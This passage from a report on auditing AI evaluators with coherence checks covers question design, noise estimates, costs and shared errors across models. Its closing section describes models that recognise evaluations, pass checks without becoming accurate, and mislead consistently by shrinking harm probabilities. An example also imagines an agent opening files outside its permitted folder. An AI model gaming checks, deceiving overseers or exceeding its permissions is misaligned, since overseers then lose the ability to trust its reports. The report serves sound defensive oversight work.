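1. **Choose questions whose logical relation is certain.** Fixed templates are safest, and each question should repeat the definitions it depends on. The set should include some relations that require inference, since models often pass the simplest checks.
2. **Ask each question in a separate request.** The readout and settings should stay the same. Otherwise a gap may reflect the change in method.
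3. **Estimate the noise.** Repeating some questions in the same words shows how much the answers vary by chance. Asking others in new words shows how much they depend on phrasing.
4. **Send the largest conflicts to a person.** The reviewer should first confirm that the questions really are related as assumed, then judge the case without treating either answer as correct.
5. **Set a separate threshold for each form of question.** The same number can mean different things in different forms.

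For example, suppose an evaluator reads the log of an AI agent whose rules forbid it to open files outside one folder. The evaluator gives a probability of 0.12 that the agent broke a rule and 0.30 that it opened a file outside the folder. Opening such a file breaks a rule, so the second probability can't be higher than the first if the two are coherent. If repeated answers to the same question typically differ by 0.02, the gap of 0.18 is far too large to be noise, and a person should look at the log. With an alarm threshold of 0.20, asking only whether the agent broke a rule would have raised no alarm.

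Automatically combining forecasting questions on unrelated topics produces odd questions, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows. To avoid this, Paleka and colleagues had a model rate how relevant the questions in each combination were to each other, and kept the 200 highest-rated combinations out of 2,000 for each rule.

The questions should also concern facts that the answers can't change. Fluri and colleagues warn that their framework doesn't yet handle predictions that influence the outcome. If an evaluator predicts that a server will fail and engineers repair it in response, later answers describe a different situation, so a conflict with the earlier prediction may not be an error.

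The fifth step follows Li and colleagues' advice not to mix probabilities from different forms of question in one decision rule, because Jev's answers to them often disagreed. Jev's developer also advises against reusing thresholds across formats.

The cost of coherence checks depends on the model. Li and colleagues paid about 8 cents for 3,360 requests to Jev. Potash's 1,590 questions cost $4 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 with Grok 4.7. An organization can limit the expense by auditing a sample of cases and adding more linked questions only where a mistake would be serious.

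Reviewers should also examine a random sample of verdicts without large conflicts, because otherwise they can't estimate how many errors the audit misses. Suppose an audit flags 50 of 1,000 verdicts, and 30% of the flagged verdicts and 10% of the rest are wrong. A flagged verdict is then three times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but the flagged verdicts contain only 15 of the 110 errors. Sending low-confidence verdicts to reviewers as well could catch some of the other 95, but not the errors made with high confidence.

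### Coherent mistakes

The most serious limit of coherence checks is that a set of wrong answers can be perfectly coherent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures how much this matters when two models judge the same claims. Pipelines often treat agreement between models as a sign that a verdict is correct, but both models may accept the same false claim.

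The researchers paired each claim with an opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", so that exactly one claim in each pair is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error that anyone can detect without knowing the answer. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts are consistent and the check misses the error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check reveals 6 shared errors and misses 4.

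Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. The researchers also trained probes to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. The probes were more accurate, but contradictions revealed as little as 5% of their shared errors, because probes trained on both claims of a pair often got both wrong without contradicting themselves.

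Pairing models from different families didn't reliably reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one kind of probe, that share was 8.9% for models from different families and 9.8% for models from the same family. With another kind, it was 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family.

Uninformative and overconfident evaluators can also pass coherence checks. An audit should therefore report how much an evaluator's answers vary between cases and how often they are extreme, and test their accuracy on some labelled cases.

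Models that are more self-consistent may also make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten frontier models produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether their output had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more clinical mistakes from a physician-validated set. One possible reason is that a model that misunderstands a concept will apply the same misunderstanding in both steps.

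This result is compatible with Potash's because Mancoridis and Hitzig compared different models and didn't test whether answers followed the rules of probability, while Potash compared answers from the same model. In the forecasting studies, however, more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Whether consistency is a good reason to choose one model over another therefore depends on the task and the kind of consistency, so buyers have reason to test it on their own cases.

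### When a model learns to pass the checks

A model that recognizes a coherence check can satisfy it without becoming more accurate. In 2023, GPT-4 could already reduce its negation errors by working out the opposite question itself, and today's models can do far more reasoning before they answer. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognize an evaluation and change their behaviour. Mixing linked questions into ordinary work, in varied wordings and at different times, would make the checks harder to recognize.

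Even hidden checks can't catch a model that misleads consistently. Suppose a model halves the probability of every outcome in which an action causes harm, and moves the difference to the harmless outcomes. The altered probabilities still form a single distribution, so no coherence check can expose the model if it answers every question from that distribution. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might help detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That may be true of a model that invents each false answer separately, but not of one that applies the same distortion everywhere.

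Repairing an evaluator's probabilities by projection also removes a warning sign, because it reduces every gap to zero, including gaps that came from serious mistakes. An organization that does this should therefore measure and store the original gaps first. If reviewers see only the repaired numbers, they can't tell whether the evaluator's original answers agreed or strongly contradicted each other.

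Training a model to be consistent has a similar effect but leaves no original conflicts to store. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a model trained to answer opposite claims consistently will make almost all its errors by getting both claims wrong. The check then finds almost nothing, however many errors remain. In the training experiments described earlier, some models became coherent while guessing. Similarly, if training penalizes disagreement between a Scientist AI's two ways of answering, their agreement shows that the training worked but is much weaker evidence that the answers are true.

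Overseers can reserve some logical relations for testing and never use them in training or repair. Both Fluri and colleagues and Paleka and colleagues found that improving one kind of consistency often left other kinds unchanged or made them worse, so the reserved checks may still reveal errors after a model has learned to pass the ones used in training. If a model passes the reserved checks too, people have to look for its remaining errors in other ways, such as verifying a random sample of its answers against evidence the model didn't supply.
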